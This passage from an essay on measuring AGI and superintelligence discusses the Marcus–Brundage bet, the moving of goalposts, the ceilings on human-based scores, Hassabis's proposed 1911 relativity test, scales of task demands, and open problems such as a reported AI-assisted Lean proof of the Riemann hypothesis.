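| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write a short biography or obituary without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
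| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage's side is a fair bet only if AI's chance of success is at least 20 in 22, or about 91%.

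The bet's rules address several problems that other tests have left open. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, which excludes the "big switch", but developers may adapt a system to each task within reason. The suggested limit is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges decides, and it may count a task that AI could clearly do even if nobody has tried it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, to keep the bet from depending on progress in hardware.

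The pass mark is very high for a test of human-level intelligence. A system must succeed at eight tasks, and only seven don't require prize-winning work, so it must also write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly any human could do that. Even the other seven may be too hard to represent what ordinary adults can do, since the obituaries have to match those in the *New York Times*. Eight successes would be impressive evidence of general ability, but Brundage could lose the bet even if a system matched most people at everything.

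After Astra's release, gleem discussed Marcus's remark that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet, in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. The judges have another year before the deadline. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for the video game task, but those games are tiny grid puzzles, while the bet covers almost any game. The last task is probably the closest to completion, given how much mathematics AI has formalised since September. To complete it, a system would have to formalise 20 papers from different areas without a single failure.

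### When people raise the bar

Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". In a blog post, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Forrester argues that he helped write the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. In fact, Marcus's bet on those tasks came before the definition, but Forrester is right that several of them are far beyond what most people can do.

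The complaint is much older than Astra. *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle in which someone shows that a new AI fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find other tasks. Musser writes that the whole field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance, from chess to chatbots.

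On a more charitable reading, we learn something about the task each time a model passes. People could reasonably have thought that grandmaster chess required broad intelligence, until programs that could only play chess started beating grandmasters. After that, it would have been a mistake to keep treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

Both readings make sense in terms of probability. Suppose someone gives a new model a 10% chance of being an AGI, and thinks that any AGI would pass a certain test and that 25% of other systems would too. If the model passes, the 10% should rise to about 31%. If they then learn that 80% of other systems can pass, it should fall back to about 12%. It is reasonable to raise the 25% estimate because clearly narrow systems have passed, but someone who raises it only because the newest model passed, and they are sure that model can't be an AGI, is moving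 the goalposts.

One way to check a test is to look for systems that pass it but are obviously not general, such as the combination of competition programs that did well on ARC-AGI-1. Another is to see whether a pass carries over to other tasks that should need the same ability. Claude Opus 5's high score on ARC-AGI-2, for example, didn't carry over to ARC-AGI-3.

If ordinary people find each new test as easy as the last, the designers are finding real gaps in what machines can do. Otherwise, they are partly just making the test harder for everyone. People's scores on ARC-AGI have fallen with each version. They solved 64% of the first version's evaluation puzzles, 60% of the second version's puzzles and 42% of the public games they tried in the third. These figures come from different groups and conditions, but the decline is worth watching, especially as the next version may test for genuinely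 new ideas.

Writing down the standard beforehand also makes it easier to notice if someone changes it later. Before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its position when Astra passed. Some critics have conceded. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked inflated predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he has conceded.

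Even a written criterion leaves room for judgement. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she later decided the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked again.

Companies are tempted to do the opposite and lower the standard for AGI. Musser observes that the leading AI labs now try to erase the distinction between machine and human that earlier researchers tried to preserve. If a company claims AGI without defining it, the claim is as hard to refute as a denial whose standard keeps changing.

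### Where human scores stop

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and other pioneers of the field expected machines to go past it, because there is no reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible. But tests based on human performance give little information above that level.

A percentile can't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample. It doesn't even show that the system exceeds everyone outside it. If a system beats all $n$ people in a random sample, the largest share $q$ of the population that might still beat it, at 95% confidence, is given by

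$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad q\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 1,000 people, $q$ is about 0.3%. The world has roughly six billion adults, so around 18 million of them could still outperform the system. To support a claim of superintelligence, testers would have to recruit the best specialists in each field, because a representative sample includes hardly any of them.

IQ scores have the same problem. Modern tests convert a person's rank among people of the same age into a score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a normal distribution, about one person in 32,000 would score 160 or more. A score of 200 or more would occur about once in 76 billion people, roughly nine times the number now alive. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale based its norms on 2,200 people and gives scores only up to 160. An IQ of 250 for a machine would therefore be an extrapolation,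 because there are no people at that level to rank it against.

Human working time has no such ceiling in principle, but METR calculates it from successful attempts. If nobody has finished a task, there are no times to average, and we know only that it takes longer than anyone has spent on it.

Chess players avoid the ceiling by rating programs on games the programs play against each other, so the ratings can keep rising after the programs surpass every human. This method works for anything two systems can compete at, but it would be much harder to apply to medicine or government.

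### General relativity from a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *The Free Press Journal* reported the proposal in October 2026.

The test is attractive partly because the training data can't contain the answer if the cut-off works, and the answer is precise enough to check. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for this. The necessary geometry was also in print. Einstein calculated in 1911 that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct value, so a system that got it right would have gone beyond what he knew at the time.

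Nobody could give the test to Astra or any other existing model, since they were all trained on text about general relativity. Developers would have to train a new model on far less text than today's models use. A pass would mostly be evidence about their training method, and a failure might only mean that the model had too little text to learn from. Later knowledge could also leak in through a modern editor's footnote to an old paper, or through the researchers' instructions. Telling the model to work on gravity would be a large hint, because part of Einstein's achievement was choosing the problem.

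Almost everyone alive would fail a test that requires rediscovering general relativity, so a machine doesn't need to pass it to match people. As a test for superintelligence, it is in one sense too easy, because a person has already passed it. A machine that passed would have equalled one of the best physicists in history at one task, but it might still be unable to count mugs. Repeating the test with other dates and discoveries, in biology and economics as well as physics, would give a better idea of the machine's range.

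### Scales of task demands

Another alternative is to measure what tasks require, so that a score no longer depends on how many people can do them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe 18 scales for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, several areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a task is. Hernández-Orallo, a member of the team, had earlier argued that IQ tests were not for machines.

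For each scale, they wrote a description of every level, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above for very high demand. They then had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A question about a contract dispute might rate 4 for knowledge of law and only 2 for reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, as with METR's time horizons.

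The ratings help to explain why a model fails. If it fails questions that need a lot of legal knowledge but correctly answers equally hard reasoning questions, it probably lacks the legal knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether particular models would answer new questions correctly, with about 88% accuracy. A benchmark average can't do that, because a new question may require a different mixture of abilities.

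In principle the scales have no upper limit, so a system could score above any human. In practice the top levels are difficult to rate, because somebody has to describe what separates level 7 from level 8 and recognise it in a question, and people are poor judges of problems that none of them can solve. A stronger model could do the rating, but then we would have to trust its difficulty ratings. The scales also don't include a threshold. A rule such as "above the best human on all 18" would again require finding and testing the best humans.

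### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems don't require a human score for comparison, because no human has solved them yet. The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians knew that, apart from some easily understood ones, these zeros lie within 1/2 of a certain line, and the hypothesis says that they all lie exactly on it. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already reduced the 1/2 to 3/8. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

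The proof is strong evidence in ways that test scores are not. It could not have been in any training data, and Lean would reject an invalid argument however persuasive it sounded. Researchers had also picked out the problem in advance, which matters because, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one could reasonably ask after earlier successes whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that people had named this problem as a warning sign more often than any other. Yudkowsky also says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

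It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that AGI can't have arrived because an AGI wouldn't have needed him. I don't think this follows, because nearly every human mathematician would also have needed help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Needing help therefore can't show that a machine falls short of people in general. It does count against calling Claude a superintelligence, which shouldn't need a guide.

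The comparison should also include the generations of excellent mathematicians who worked on the problem without Claude and failed. To separate Alpöge's contribution from Claude's, researchers could give Claude to mathematicians of different abilities and record how much they had to tell it. Some informal evidence suggests that a guide doesn't always need to be a leading expert. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old student solved combinatorial conjectures that November with an AI system running from her laptop. Those were smaller problems, though, and VentureBeat also notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

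Open problems are awkward to use as a scale. Each one works only once, because its solution soon ends up in the training data. Nobody knows how hard a problem is until somebody has solved it, and some may stay open mainly because few people have tried. Published successes are also a biased sample unless developers report their failures, so it matters a lot that people had named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand.

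A list of open problems that researchers chose in advance, with a rule about human help, would be a much better test of superintelligence than any human percentile, but it would have to go well beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", but superintelligence as usually defined also includes work that nobody can test so clearly. A computer can check a proof line by line, but to find out whether a machine's plan for reforming a country's schools was better than any human plan so far, people would have to try it and wait years for the results, and they might still disagree about whether it had worked.
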